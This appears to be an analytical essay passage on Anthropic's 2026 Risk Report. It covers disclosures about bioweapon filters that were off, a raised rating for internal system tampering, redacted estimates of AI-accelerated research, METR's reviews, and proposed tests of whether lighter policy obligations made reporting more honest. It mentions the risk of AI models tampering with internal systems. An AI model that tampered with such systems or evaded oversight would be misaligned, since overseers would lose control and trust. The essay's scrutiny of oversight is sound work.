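In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors while its bioweapon filters were off, and downgraded its February verdict, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The company's rewritten policy requires it to report noteworthy departures from its stated safeguards, which may partly explain the disclosure. Anthropic also raised one of its risk ratings from "very low" to "low" after several security incidents, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026).

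The report was less frank about automated research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described AI as making research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. The central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one set of private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July.

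"Less than two" was literally true, and most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. But readers of the public version could not tell how close the decision was. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so readers still can't check it.

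On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) found the declaration in an amendment to the company's share prospectus but found no separate announcement on its website.

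This is the kind of crossing that Karnofsky said could have been extremely damaging under the old policy, so it is the best evidence so far that reducing the obligations triggered by a crossing encourages honesty. The evidence is far from conclusive, because other factors may also have encouraged disclosure. American law makes companies liable for misleading investors in a prospectus, which discourages understatement. Investors might also welcome the news that AI is speeding up a company's research. METR had just said publicly that an earlier crossing was plausible. Anthropic had also already finished one of the duties attached to the threshold, the work on finding weaknesses in its filters.

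The declaration may not trigger the mandatory outside review, which applies to reports on models that have crossed the threshold. Anthropic did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had crossed it. Zinner notes that the company was still "evaluating the implications".

The February rewrite makes a worse before-and-after comparison than Pakistan's tax reform, because Anthropic moved some of the thresholds and replaced some of the tests at about the same time. An outside team could use the company's unredacted records to judge the 2025 and 2026 models against one fixed definition. If Anthropic's conclusions were too optimistic before the rewrite and accurate afterwards, that would suggest its reporting had improved. The evidence would be stronger if the change appeared only for thresholds whose duties had become lighter, and not for known biological weapons, where the protections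 stayed the same.

The same team could count how often a serious doubt in the private version of a report is missing from the public one. It could also examine later corrections. Honest mistakes should sometimes make a model look too dangerous and sometimes too safe. If new evidence about the same models keeps showing that the company's earlier assessments were too reassuring, lower costs have not removed the bias.
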